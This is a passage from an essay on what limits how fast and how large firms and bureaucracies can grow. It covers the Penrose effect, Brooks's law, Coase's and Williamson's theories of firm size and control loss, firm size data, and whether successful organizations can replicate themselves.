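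Individual firms could also be ageing even if the overall death rate is constant. Weak firms tend to die first, so the surviving firms should be stronger on average, and their death rate should fall. If it stays level, the survivors may be getting more fragile, which would roughly offset the loss of the weak firms. Alternatively, firms may keep improving while their competitors improve just as fast. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but they don't support the idea that firms gain a growing advantage as they age.

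### Bureaucracies

A government department cannot go bankrupt or lose its customers to a newcomer. In 1955 the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson argued, half-jokingly, that its staff would grow whether or not there was more work to do. Between 1914 and 1928 the number of large warships in the Royal Navy fell from 62 to 20, while officials at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, increased from 2,000 to 3,569. Britain's Colonial Office grew from 372 staff in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, about 8% a year, although it had fewer territories by the end.

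Parkinson attributed this growth to the behaviour of officials. An overworked official would rather have two subordinates than share the work with an equal, who might become a rival for promotion. The subordinates then make work for each other, for instance by commenting on each other's drafts.

These figures can't prove the point, because ships and territories are poor measures of how much work there was to do. By 1928 the navy also had aircraft carriers and more complicated equipment, and a 1940 law gave the Colonial Office new duties in development and welfare. Official statistics for much of the twentieth century don't help either, because until 1998 British statisticians assumed that most government output was equal to the cost of producing it. A department that doubled its spending would therefore appear to have doubled its output.

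Later evidence supports part of Parkinson's complaint. Christopher Hood and Ruth Dixon examined about thirty years of reforms to British central government in *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015). The civil service shrank by about a third, so staff growth is not inevitable. But running costs rose in real terms, as did complaints and legal challenges. Spending on public services also grew a lot, which explains some of the increase in running costs but doesn't suggest that departments had become much better at their work.

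Public bodies also seem to last longer than companies. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman counted 175 organizations within the American federal government in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. If they had the ten-year half-life of listed companies, only five or six would have survived. But David Lewis later found that 62% of federal agencies created after 1946 had gone by 1997. Elections and reorganizations often decide which agencies close, and these don't reliably remove the least productive. An industry can improve by replacing firms stuck in competency traps, whereas a tax office may keep an outdated method until someone inside the government decides to change it.

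## What limits how fast a firm can grow?

Even with a good product, willing customers and plenty of money, a firm may be unable to expand as fast as it would like, because somebody has to teach its new hires how it works. The economist Edith Penrose built a theory of growth on this problem in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959).

### Penrose's argument

To grow, a firm needs managers to choose a new project, plan it and run it while the existing business carries on. These managers need to know the firm's products, customers and habits, and they need to know one another because they make decisions as a team. *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) adds that these decisions are too complex to write down as a blueprint for newcomers.

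A firm therefore can't hire such managers already trained. It can hire talented people, but they learn to be part of the team only by working in it. Existing managers have to show them how things are done, mostly face to face, and give them real projects to learn on. This takes time they also need for running the business and planning its expansion. If the firm hires too quickly, its managers have to neglect either the business or the recruits, and badly trained recruits will be little help with the next expansion.

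Once the recruits know their jobs, the experienced managers get their time back. Finishing a project also frees the people who ran it, and tasks that once needed careful thought become routine. The firm now has more managers than its current business needs. Penrose thought this would push it to grow again, because some of what those managers know is worth more inside the firm than anywhere else. She called unused services "a challenge to innovate, an incentive to expand" (quoted in Kor and Mahoney, 2004). In her case study of the explosives maker Hercules Powder Company, Penrose (1960) added that a firm's unused resources largely determine the direction in which it expands.

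Economists call this limit on growth the Penrose effect. Robin Marris, one of the first to write about it, was reminded of his father's remark that troop reinforcements need time to "learn each other's ways".

### Forty recruits a year

Suppose a firm has 100 experienced managers who can each spare a fifth of their time, and training a recruit takes half a manager-year. The firm then has 20 manager-years available for training each year, enough for at most 40 recruits. Training 60 recruits properly would take 30 manager-years, and the extra ten would have to come out of the 80 needed to run the business.

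This limits how fast the firm can grow but not its final size, though other things may limit that. If the first 40 recruits can train others by the second year, the firm then has 140 experienced managers and can absorb 56 more. After ten years it could have about 2,900. Penrose described the managerial limit as "receding" because each group of recruits moves it further away. If recruits need one more year before they can train anyone, the firm still grows, but at a rate that settles at about 31% a year instead of 40%.

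A fixed ceiling on percentage growth means that r, in the growth law from the first section, cannot stay above 1, however rich the firm becomes. To grow faster, the firm would have to free more of its managers' time or train people more quickly. If it halved the training time, 100 managers could absorb 80 recruits a year. An explosion would need a series of such improvements, with less and less time between them.

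But the ceiling doesn't imply that a firm's percentage growth will fall as it gets bigger, so the Penrose effect alone can't explain the fall that Naam reported at Google and Intel.

### Why faster growth costs more

Real firms can usually grow a little faster if they accept more waste. In 1969 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa expressed the Penrose effect as a cost that rises more than proportionally with the rate of growth:

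cost of growth = K × φ(g)

K is the size of the firm, including the abilities of its managers as well as its machines. The growth rate is g, and φ is a curve that gets steeper as g rises. For illustration, let φ(g) = g + 2g²:

| Growth in a year | Cost as a share of the firm's size | Cost per percentage point of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 72% | 1.8% |
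| 80% | 208% | 2.6% |

Growing by a given percentage costs a large firm the same share of its size as it costs a small one, so this version also limits a firm's growth rate but not its size. A firm that earns 28% of its size each year and reinvests all of it can grow by 20% a year. If its earnings double to 56% of its size, it can grow by only about 34% a year.

Unlike the fixed ceiling, a rising cost of growth doesn't rule out an explosion. Suppose a firm's earnings, as a share of its size, rise with the square root of its size. If the cost of growth were proportional to its rate, r would be 1.5. With the curve above, when growth is rapid, its rate increases only with the square root of those earnings, which lowers r to about 1.25. Growth still explodes, but less sharply.

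In 1989, Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool made a similar point about knowledge, arguing that research spending at a steady rate adds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for half as long. They called this effect "time compression diseconomies" and gave the example of business students, who may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even with twice as much of every input except time. Research often has to happen in order because a laboratory may need the result of one experiment to choose the next. Running both at once saves time, but the laboratory has to guess what the second should be.

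### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed development of an operating system at IBM, gave the best-known version of this idea in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The new programmers have to learn about the project from the people who would otherwise be finishing it, and someone has to divide up the work again.

Brooks admitted he was oversimplifying. Suppose four programmers are working on a project and their manager adds four recruits. For the first month, the recruits produce nothing, and each takes up half of one programmer's time. After that, all eight work at full speed.

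| Time left without recruits | Time left with four recruits |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 months |
| 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 months | 1.75 months |
| 12 months | 6.75 months |

Recruits delay this project only if it has less than six weeks to go, though the delay would be worse if eight people also had more trouble coordinating than four. Managers are most tempted to hire when a deadline is close, which is when hiring helps least. Hiring late is also expensive. With two months left, recruits save about a week, but the firm pays for 14 person-months of labour to get eight person-months of work. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later simulated software projects and similarly found that adding people to a late project always raised its cost but didn't always make it later.

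A firm can avoid much of this by hiring people long before it needs them. But then it has to know early what it will need, which is difficult if the work is inventing something.

### Does a fast year lead to a slow one?

If Penrose was right, firms that grow unusually fast in one period should tend to grow more slowly in the next. *Economies of Scale, Penrose Effect, Growth of Plants and Their Size Distribution* (Shen, 1970) was an early test of this prediction on individual plants. Tan and Mahoney list it with five later studies and describe the evidence as "supportive, but not robust", because the strength of the effect depends on the firms and on how they expand.

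In 2011 Andy Lockett and three colleagues tested the idea on 11,525 Swedish firms between 1987 and 1996. They separated organic growth, in which a firm hires its own staff, from growth through buying other firms. Faster organic growth in one year was followed by slower organic growth in the next, with a coefficient of −0.096. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019 and found a coefficient of −0.440. So if a Dutch firm's organic growth was 10 percentage points higher than usual in one year, its organic growth in the next was about 4.4 points lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with about one point lower in Sweden.

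Some of this slowdown may be an artefact of the method. The Dutch analysis compares each firm with its own average over only about four years. If a firm's growth is well above that average in one year, its growth in the other years must average out below it, even if growth varies purely by chance. In a simple regression of this kind, random growth would produce a coefficient of −0.25 with four years of data and −0.11 with nine. The Swedish data cover about nine years per firm, so if Lockett's team used the same method, chance alone could account for their result. The Dutch slowdown looks too large to be due to chance alone.

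Even a real slowdown may have a cause other than a shortage of trained managers. Lockett and his colleagues also suggested that firms that grow by hiring tend to keep pursuing similar opportunities and eventually use up the easy ones. A better test is whether growth slows most where training is hardest. In *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, Tan and Mahoney studied Japanese firms that had entered American industries.

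The results of this 2005 paper fit the theory, since rapid growth in one period slowed growth in the next in industries that relied heavily on tacit knowledge, which people can't easily write down. The same happened in highly globalized and highly unionized industries.

Their 2007 study looked at the supply of trainers. Japanese firms were better able to keep growing in America if they had sent more expatriates when they set up there, or had more experience at home beforehand. Penrose would have predicted this, because expatriates already know the firm and can train local staff. However, firms that planned to keep expanding might have sent more people in the first place.

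The Dutch data show no sign that the limit tightens as firms get bigger. The coefficient was −0.498 for firms with fewer than about eleven employees and −0.299 for larger firms, though most of those were far from large.

### Can firms escape the limit?

A firm can grow quickly by buying another firm, whose managers already know each other. But the two management teams then have to learn to work together, and Penrose pointed out that they must also reconcile their accounting, personnel rules and general policies. In Sweden, acquisitions were followed by faster organic growth the next year. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that acquisitions in the Netherlands slightly slowed organic growth at first and increased it only after two to four years. An extra 10 percentage points of growth by acquisition added a total of only about 0.2 points to organic growth over four years.

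Large firms can grow quickly by acquiring other firms. McKelvie, Wiklund and Davidsson (2006), in *A Resource-Based View on Organic and Acquired Growth*, found that large firms with high growth in total employment were shrinking once acquisitions were excluded. But buying a firm mostly moves existing workers to a new owner, and the supply of firms runs out. A company with 1,000 employees that doubled every year through acquisitions would have 131 million after 17 years, which is most of the American workforce.

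A firm that franchises doesn't have to train a salaried manager for every outlet. The franchisee puts up the money, runs the outlet and pays to use the firm's brand and methods. Tan and Mahoney cite two studies from the 1990s, by Steve Thompson and Scott Shane, in which American firms that franchised grew faster than those that opened their own outlets. Some of the difference may arise because firms with easily taught methods are more likely to franchise. Franchising works best for repeating an existing business. A restaurant chain can add a thousand outlets this way without getting better at inventing new dishes.

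Automation can speed growth further, because a firm can copy software without training it. In early 2014 the messaging service WhatsApp had about 450 million users and only about 55 employees. Physical automation is harder to rush. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, but didn't reach that rate until mid-2018, after removing some of its machinery and adding workers. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake.

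The Dutch firms had access to cloud computing and online platforms, but they still grew more slowly after a period of fast growth. Employment figures don't capture expansion without hiring, but Lucini-Paioni and colleagues got broadly similar results when they measured growth by profits. They suggest that better technology has made growth easier to manage while tougher competition has reduced the opportunities for it.

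Automation also helps more with serving customers than with improving the product. WhatsApp could add a million users without hiring anyone, but to develop new features faster, it needed more programmers, who had to learn the existing code from the people who wrote it.

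## What limits how large a firm can become?

The Penrose effect limits how quickly a firm can take on people, but given enough time, a firm might still grow to any size. If there is also a limit on size, it could explain the slowing growth Naam reported at Google and Intel. Once extra employees would bring in less than they cost, a firm's staff is in effect fixed, which keeps r below 1 in Jones's model of research.

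### Making or buying

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He first had to explain why firms exist at all, since people could buy every piece of work on the market. He argued that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each job. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is especially useful when the employer can't yet say exactly what work will be needed.

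Organizing work inside a firm also has costs, and Coase expected these to rise as the firm took on more transactions. The person in charge may find each extra task harder to organize and make more mistakes about where to use people and machines. Some people may also want more pay to work for a large firm than a small one. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organize it.

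Suppose a furniture maker spends 10 on arranging each job it buys from outside. The first job it does itself costs 4 to organize, and each further job costs 1 more than the last. The seventh costs 10, so the firm does seven jobs itself and buys the rest.

Coase thought that a firm's organizing costs would rise as its activities became more spread out and more varied, and as price changes became more likely. Growing by inventing things would therefore tend to raise these costs, because new products usually bring unfamiliar kinds of work.

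The economist Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's theory, conceded that it had begun as a tautology. In *The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988), he quoted Coase's wry definition of a tautology as "a proposition that is clearly right". We can say of a firm of any size that it stopped growing where the costs balanced. To predict its size, we have to know why and how fast organizing costs rise.

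### Links and levels

Communication is a likely limit. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 possible links and a thousand have 499,500. If everyone except the head reports to exactly one boss, a thousand people need only 999 links.

The hierarchy needs fewer links because messages travel indirectly. Suppose each manager has seven subordinates and there are four levels of managers above the workers. A message between two workers whose only common boss is the head of the firm has to be passed eight times, four up and four down. Managers also have to leave things out of their reports, because the head can't absorb reports from all 2,401 workers. Firms avoid some of this by letting people in different departments talk directly, but that brings back some of the links the hierarchy removed.

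Detours also take time, and *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* counts delays in decisions as a cost alongside wages. In *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, Patacconi (2009) found that when the returns to specialization are high, more urgent work tends to favour flatter hierarchies, in which each manager has more subordinates.

But the number of links does not have to limit size. A reader of *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* pointed out that engineers can build networks of n computers whose total communication grows only in proportion to n log n. Going from a thousand machines to a million then doubles the communication per machine, whereas it would rise a thousandfold if every machine had to contact every other. Such networks work best for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as looking up web addresses.

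### Control loss

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firm size is limited because messages get distorted as they pass through the hierarchy. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from a picture of an owl, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. As a firm grows, its messages pass through more people. Its head also has limited attention, and so knows less about each department as the number of departments grows.

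Williamson called the loss of a boss's intention as it passes down a hierarchy "control loss". If a fraction a of the intention survives each pass, a^p survives p passes. If every manager has s subordinates, there are s^p workers at the bottom. Adding another level multiplies the number of workers by s but their total useful output by only a × s.

Suppose a worker who does exactly what the head wants produces 100 and costs 60, each pass keeps 90% of the intention, and each manager has seven subordinates:

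| Passes | Workers | Output per worker | Surplus after paying workers | Surplus after also paying managers 60 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 81 | 1,029 | 549 |
| 3 | 343 | 73 | 4,425 | 1,005 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 66 | 13,470 | −10,530 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 59 | −15,983 | −184,043 |

If we ignore managers' pay, the fifth pass loses money, because each worker then produces 59 and costs 60. That caps the firm at about 2,400 workers. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) explains that Williamson's own formula includes managers' pay. If managers earn the same as workers, the most profitable size falls to 343 workers.

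Real firms can be far larger. Walmart has about 2.1 million employees, which would take eight passes if each manager had seven subordinates. On these numbers, its workers would produce 43 each and the company would collapse. The example is too pessimistic partly because it gives no value to anything a worker does without instructions from the top. A shop assistant can serve customers well even if head office's instructions arrive garbled. The example also ignores economies of scale and assumes that managers lose the same share of every message, however simple.

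It also leaves out correction. In 1980, Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller proposed a model in which good monitoring lets a firm grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn rejected it, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. That is true of a message passed once along a chain, but a boss can also inspect the finished product.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think control fails eventually even if a firm never grows. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers make her information worse. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of the ten runs they show, even though her subordinate was honest and obedient and nothing changed in the outside world. But the collapse depends on their assumption that a poor question distorts the answer more than proportionally. In an earlier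 version, where the distortion was proportional, control varied but never collapsed.

### Can good supervision remove the limit?

Managers' pay alone doesn't limit a firm's size. If each manager has seven subordinates, a firm needs about one manager for every six workers, whether it has three levels or ten. Goubko and Mishin (2008), in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, describe a 1960 model by Martin Beckmann in which administrative costs stay roughly proportional to the size of the firm, as long as pay doesn't rise too steeply from one level to the next.

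In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978), the limit on a firm's size depends on whether employees know when someone is checking their work. Suppose they know, and work only while the boss is watching. If each boss can watch a subordinate for 90% of the boss's own working time, each level works 90% as much as the level above, and losses build up as in Williamson's example. If the checks come at random, employees can't tell when it is safe to stop. A large enough penalty for idleness can then keep everyone working, including the managers who do the checking, so adding levels doesn't reduce effort.

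Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider this result mistaken and cite a 1981 refutation by Antonio Camacho and William White. Even if the result holds, it deals only with laziness. An employee who works hard can still misunderstand the instructions, and Williamson thought control loss would occur even when everybody shared the boss's aims.

Goubko and Mishin built a model in which the firm chooses its best hierarchy and its managers' effort. Profit either peaks at some size or may keep rising indefinitely, depending on how quickly managers' work gets harder as their units grow. They considered both outcomes possible for realistic parameter values, so theory alone doesn't establish that a limit exists.

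### Why not buy small firms and leave them alone?

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson posed a puzzle for any theory of what limits a firm's size. A large firm could buy a small one, let it carry on as before and intervene only when that would raise profits. The combined firm should then do at least as well as the two did separately. A single firm could repeat this until it had absorbed the whole economy.

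He answered that nobody can enforce the promise to intervene only when it helps. Suppose the small firm's owner stays on as its manager. Before the sale, she kept all of its profit and paid for its machines. Now she gets a salary and a bonus based on profit, and head office decides how to calculate that profit. If head office offers her all of her division's profit, she may skimp on maintenance, because the parent company will have to replace the machines. Head office may also interfere because it misjudges a situation or other managers have lobbied it.

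Weaker incentives may especially harm research, where individual contributions are hard to measure. Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006) review several older studies of this in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* Todd Zenger found that small firms in Silicon Valley attracted better engineers than large ones and tied pay more closely to performance. Jacob Schmookler reported that firms with more than 5,000 employees spent over twice as much per patent as small firms did. Patents are a crude measure, since a large firm may patent only its most valuable inventions. But if the pattern is real, a firm that spends its profits on more researchers gets less research per dollar as it grows.

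### Specialists and difficult problems

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992) explained the size of teams by weighing specialization against coordination. In a larger team, each person can concentrate on a narrower job and get better at it, but fitting the jobs together takes more effort. Suppose each member of a team of n people produces 10√n through specialization and loses n to coordination. The best size is 25, where output per person after the loss is highest, with each person producing 50 and losing 25. If new knowledge doubles the gain from specialization, the best size becomes 100. Halving the loss to coordination at every team size also raises it to 100.

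On this view, a limit on firm size rises as people learn more. But specialists need not all work for the same firm. A car maker can buy its brakes from a company that makes only brakes, so growing knowledge may produce a larger network of firms instead of a larger firm.

Luis Garicano (2000) described a kind of hierarchy that suffers much less from control loss, because it mainly passes problems upward. Workers learn to handle common problems and ask for help with the rest. Suppose 1,000 workers each meet ten problems a day and solve 95% of them. They pass the other 500 to ten managers, who handle 50 a day each. The managers solve 90% of those, leaving 50 for one expert. To add another 1,000 workers, the firm needs only ten more managers and one more expert.

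Passing hard problems up to managers and then experts works well when most problems are familiar. If workers and managers can each solve only half the problems they meet, 1,000 workers need 100 managers and 50 experts. Organizations that are changing how they work, or inventing something, are closer to this case. A restaurant chain may therefore find it much easier to employ 100,000 cooks than 100,000 researchers.

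### What the data on firm size show

Canbäck and colleagues tested Williamson's ideas on 784 listed American manufacturers with sales above $500 million. They used the number of management levels as a proxy for distorted communication. Firms with more levels were somewhat less profitable, but chance alone would produce a link that strong about one time in five. So the study gives little support to the mechanism in the control-loss example.

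The study found stronger effects for "bureaucratic insularity", the tendency of senior managers in large firms to lose touch with reality and answer to nobody. But it measured insularity by the company's age and how long its officers had worked there, and young companies often grow faster for other reasons, such as being in a new industry. It measured weak incentives by research spending as a share of sales, which it linked to lower profits. Accounting may explain much of that link, because firms usually deduct research spending from profit at once, while any benefits come later. The study also found that economies of scale raised profits, which may be why large firms survive despite their drawbacks.

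If there were one best size, we would expect many firms to be close to it. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, used data on about 5.5 million American firms in 1997 and found nothing of the kind. Over most of the range, the share of firms above a given size was inversely proportional to that size, so firms ten times as large were about a tenth as common. A distribution that follows this rule is called a Zipf distribution. The last column below starts from the first row and applies the rule to the rest:

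| Employees | Firms in 1997 | Firms predicted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3,281–9,841 | 1,657 | 1,657 |
| 9,842–29,524 | 610 | 552 |
| 29,525–88,573 | 178 | 184 |
| 88,574–265,720 | 48 | 61 |
| 265,721–797,161 | 6 | 20 |
| More than 797,161 | 0 | 10 |

The Zipf rule fits well up to almost 90,000 employees, but there are fewer firms above that size than it predicts. *Heavy Tailed, but not Zipf*, a 2021 working paper based on confidential Census Bureau data, also finds that the rule fits American firms poorly, even among the largest. A lognormal distribution, which has fewer very large firms, fits better. Rising organizing costs might explain the shortage, but so might antitrust law or the size of the American market.

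A lognormal distribution of firm sizes arises if each firm's percentage growth is random and doesn't depend on its size. In the growth law, that corresponds to r = 1, with neither an explosion nor a ceiling. Other processes can produce similar distributions, so the distribution is only weak evidence about r.

### Firms and cities

In *Scale* (2017), the physicist Geoffrey West compared firms with cities. Wages and patents in cities tend to rise with population to the power of about 1.15, so a city with ten times as many people has about fourteen times the total wages and patents. In listed American companies, sales and profits rise more slowly than the number of employees. If the exponent were 0.9, for instance, a company with ten times as many employees would earn about eight times as much.

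This difference matters for growth if some income has to cover upkeep. Suppose a firm with N employees earns 2 × N^0.9, spends N on upkeep, and puts the rest into growth. At 1,024 employees, upkeep takes all of its income and the firm stops growing. With an exponent above 1, income pulls further ahead of upkeep as N rises, and growth keeps accelerating. West and his colleagues concluded that cities would reach infinite size at a finite date if nothing else intervened. The growth law gives the same result for any system when r is above 1.

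The comparison may overstate the advantage of cities, which attract ambitious people from elsewhere. Another reader in the discussion of Benthall's post objected that cities also depend on food and roads from outside, and suspected that counting these would erase the advantage. Differences between industries may also make large firms look worse. Retailers and restaurant chains employ many people and earn little per person, but a software company wouldn't necessarily become less profitable per person by growing.

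Even if the exponents are right, small improvements can greatly raise the limit on a firm's size. If the firm in the example earns 10% more at every size, its limit rises from 1,024 employees to about 2,650.

### Does the ceiling move?

Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger by making distant activities cheaper to organize. But he added in a footnote that the telephone could make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of buying from outside more than the cost of organizing work inside the firm. Suppose it cuts the furniture maker's cost of organizing each job by 2. If buying from outside still costs 10 per job, the firm grows from seven jobs to nine. If the telephone also reduces that cost to 6, the firm shrinks from seven jobs to five.

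Both effects seem to occur. Large American companies spread in the nineteenth century along with the railways and the telegraph. A century later, Erik Brynjolfsson and three colleagues (1994) found that average firm size tended to fall after heavier investment in information technology. According to Canbäck and colleagues, employment at large manufacturers in the United States fell from 16 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1994, although total private employment grew. These companies' share of manufacturing value added held steady through the 1980s, so at least part of the decline in jobs probably came from automation and buying more from suppliers.

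Markus Poschke (2018) found that firms are larger on average in richer countries, and that average firm size in the United States grew as the country became richer. One possible reason is cheaper coordination. Another, which Robert Lucas suggested in 1978, is that rising wages lead people with small businesses to take jobs in larger ones.

The largest firms have grown too. When Canbäck researched *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2004), no American business had more than a million employees. Walmart now has about two million. If there is a fixed limit on firm size, it must be higher than the largest firms of that time suggested.

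Firms have also raised the limit on their size by reorganizing. In the early twentieth century, Du Pont and General Motors replaced company-wide departments for sales and production with divisions that each ran their own business. Top managers could then leave daily decisions to the divisions, so fewer instructions had to pass from the top of the firm to the bottom. Henry Armour and David Teece studied the American oil industry and found that firms with this structure earned a return on shareholders' equity about two percentage points higher than other firms between 1955 and 1968.

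This improved how organizations work, and it helped firms grow and so pay for further improvements. But rivals could copy it. None of the largest American firms had such divisions in 1919, but 84% had them by 1979. The telephone was even easier to share, because the company that developed it made its money by connecting everyone else.

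## Why do the best organizations not copy themselves?

Rivals eventually copied the divisional structure of Du Pont and General Motors, but a whole firm is much harder to copy. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why today's businesses aren't all descended from one very efficient firm of fifty years ago. Firms differ widely in efficiency, and the worst tend to go bankrupt. If the best could copy themselves, their copies would take over one industry after another, until even better variants replaced them. But when a large company spins off a division, the new firm may lack whatever made the parent good. Branwen concludes that corporations have variation and selection but lack replication, which evolution also needs.

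A firm that could spend its profits on exact copies of its best teams might escape the limits on growth described in the last two sections. How well this would work depends on replication fidelity, which is how closely a copy of an organization, team or worker matches the original in ability.

### How large are the gaps?

Economists usually compare firms by total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given quantity of labour, machinery and materials. In *What Determines Productivity?*, Syverson (2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured inputs. He cites Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, who found ratios of roughly five to one in China and India. Their method puts the American ratio at about 3.3, so the countries differ by less than a comparison of 1.92 with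 five suggests.

Output per hour varies even more, partly because some plants have more machinery. In 2015, a plant at the 75th percentile earned about 150% more revenue per hour of work than one at the 25th, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Product Helps Us Understand Economic Performance By Industry* (2019).

Some of the variation comes from poor data. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, estimated how much manufacturing would gain if labour and capital moved to the plants where they would earn most. Correcting for measurement error cut the estimated gain by 20% in India and 60% in the United States. This suggests caution about the American figures, although it isn't an estimate of the productivity gap itself. But most studies measure output by revenue, which can hide differences in physical efficiency because efficient plants tend to charge less.

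### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population. Applied to an industry, it says that average productivity can rise because more productive firms grow faster, or because the productivity of firms and their new units changes. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a firm's productivity and w is its growth factor, so a firm that grows by 20% has w = 1.2. A bar or an E means an average, and Δ means a change. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if productive firms grow faster than others. In the last term, Δz is the change from a firm's productivity now to the average productivity, a year later, of everything it has become, including any new units.

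Take an industry of 100 equal firms. Half have productivity 2 and grow by 20%, while the other half have productivity 1 and don't grow. The average of w × z is 1.7, and the product of the separate averages is 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65, so the covariance is 0.05. Dividing by the average growth factor, 1.1, gives a gain of about 0.045. Whether the industry keeps that gain depends on the new units:

| Productivity of new units | Gain from selection | Loss in copying | New average |
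|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the same as the parent | 0.045 | 0 | 1.545 |
| 1.75, halfway to the industry average | 0.045 | 0.023 | 1.523 |
| 1.5, the industry average | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.5 |

In the last row, good firms grow faster every year, but the industry doesn't improve at all. With perfect copying, good firms would make up about 97% of the industry after twenty years, and average productivity would be close to 2.

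It would never go above 2, though, because copying only spreads the best existing method, and somebody still has to invent a better one. Perfect replication would let the best firms take over their industries, but an explosion would also require the copies to improve their methods faster as their numbers grew.

### Do corporations evolve?

Eliezer Yudkowsky used a simpler form of the equation, with only the covariance term, in his 2007 post *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was answering the claim that natural selection must operate wherever competitors have limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that selection also depends on how faithfully competitors pass those characteristics on. A corporation gets much of its character from a few senior people, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission."

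Losses in copying compound over generations. If each new firm keeps half of its parent's advantage, a great-great-grandchild keeps only a sixteenth. DNA, by contrast, has about one copying error per hundred million letters in each generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population, and an adaptation that depends on that gene can only spread afterwards. No family of firms has had nearly that many generations.

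He accepted that bankruptcy removes bad firms, but argued that this doesn't make new firms better, just as stars burning out early doesn't make new stars last longer. He concluded that people design the complicated features of corporations, and that selection by bankruptcy adds very little.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had taken a more favourable view of inheritance in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that a firm's routines, its regular ways of doing things such as making a product or setting a price, act like genes. Employees remember a routine by performing it, and a firm that expands can use its existing plant as a template. In their theory, firms can also search for better routines and pass on what they find, so improvement doesn't depend on random mutations.

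The two views are compatible on many points. Nelson and Winter's theory doesn't require firms to have hundreds of generations of offspring, because a successful routine spreads when the firm that uses it grows. Routines do have to survive that growth, and Steven Klepper's research on the early American car industry suggests that some do. New car firms whose founders had worked for leading makers such as Olds tended to last longer than other newcomers. But the leading makers may have attracted the most talented people, so the founders didn't necessarily learn their skill there.

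A firm may even fail to copy itself from one year to the next. Syverson reports that if a plant is 10% more productive than its competitors this year, it will typically be 6–8% more productive next year. If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, only 8–33% of it would remain after five years. Errors in the data exaggerate this decline, because a plant that looks unusually productive in one year may just have had its productivity overestimated.

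One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that other firms can copy a successful idea without anything like reproduction. Another answered that W. Edwards Deming and others had urged American manufacturers to adopt statistical quality control from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, and few had done so. Even where copying works, it helps other firms catch up with the best one, which makes it harder for that firm to pull far ahead.

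### Teaching Indian textile firms to manage

Productive firms may just have better machines or locations, in which case copying their methods wouldn't help other firms. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested this with an experiment on large Indian textile firms. The experiment gave randomly chosen plants free advice from a consulting firm and compared them with a control group.

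In an earlier brief, also called *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom (2011) reports that the consultants found rubbish and old equipment blocking the factory floors, and that nobody kept proper track of yarn or spare parts. Over four months, the consultants introduced basic practices already standard in Europe, Japan and America, such as labelling the yarn and recording the stock on a computer. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

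So management practices affect productivity, and outsiders can transfer some of them. But a plant at the bottom of a fivefold gap would need about ten successive improvements of 17% to reach the top, and the experiment tested only one.

The practices weren't secret, yet the firms hadn't adopted them. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, owners apparently didn't believe that well-known practices such as measuring defects would raise their profits. They often hadn't heard of less common ones, such as daily factory meetings. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, calls this evidence speculative.

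Well-run competitors had trouble expanding enough to drive such firms out of business. Bloom found that only members of the owning family held senior positions, because overloaded courts made it hard to prosecute an outside manager for fraud. The owner of one of the best-managed firms said he couldn't expand because he had "no sons, no brothers". This is an extreme version of the Penrose effect, in which the firm refuses to train outsiders for senior jobs at all. Tariffs also kept out foreign competitors, and a lack of finance kept out new Indian ones.

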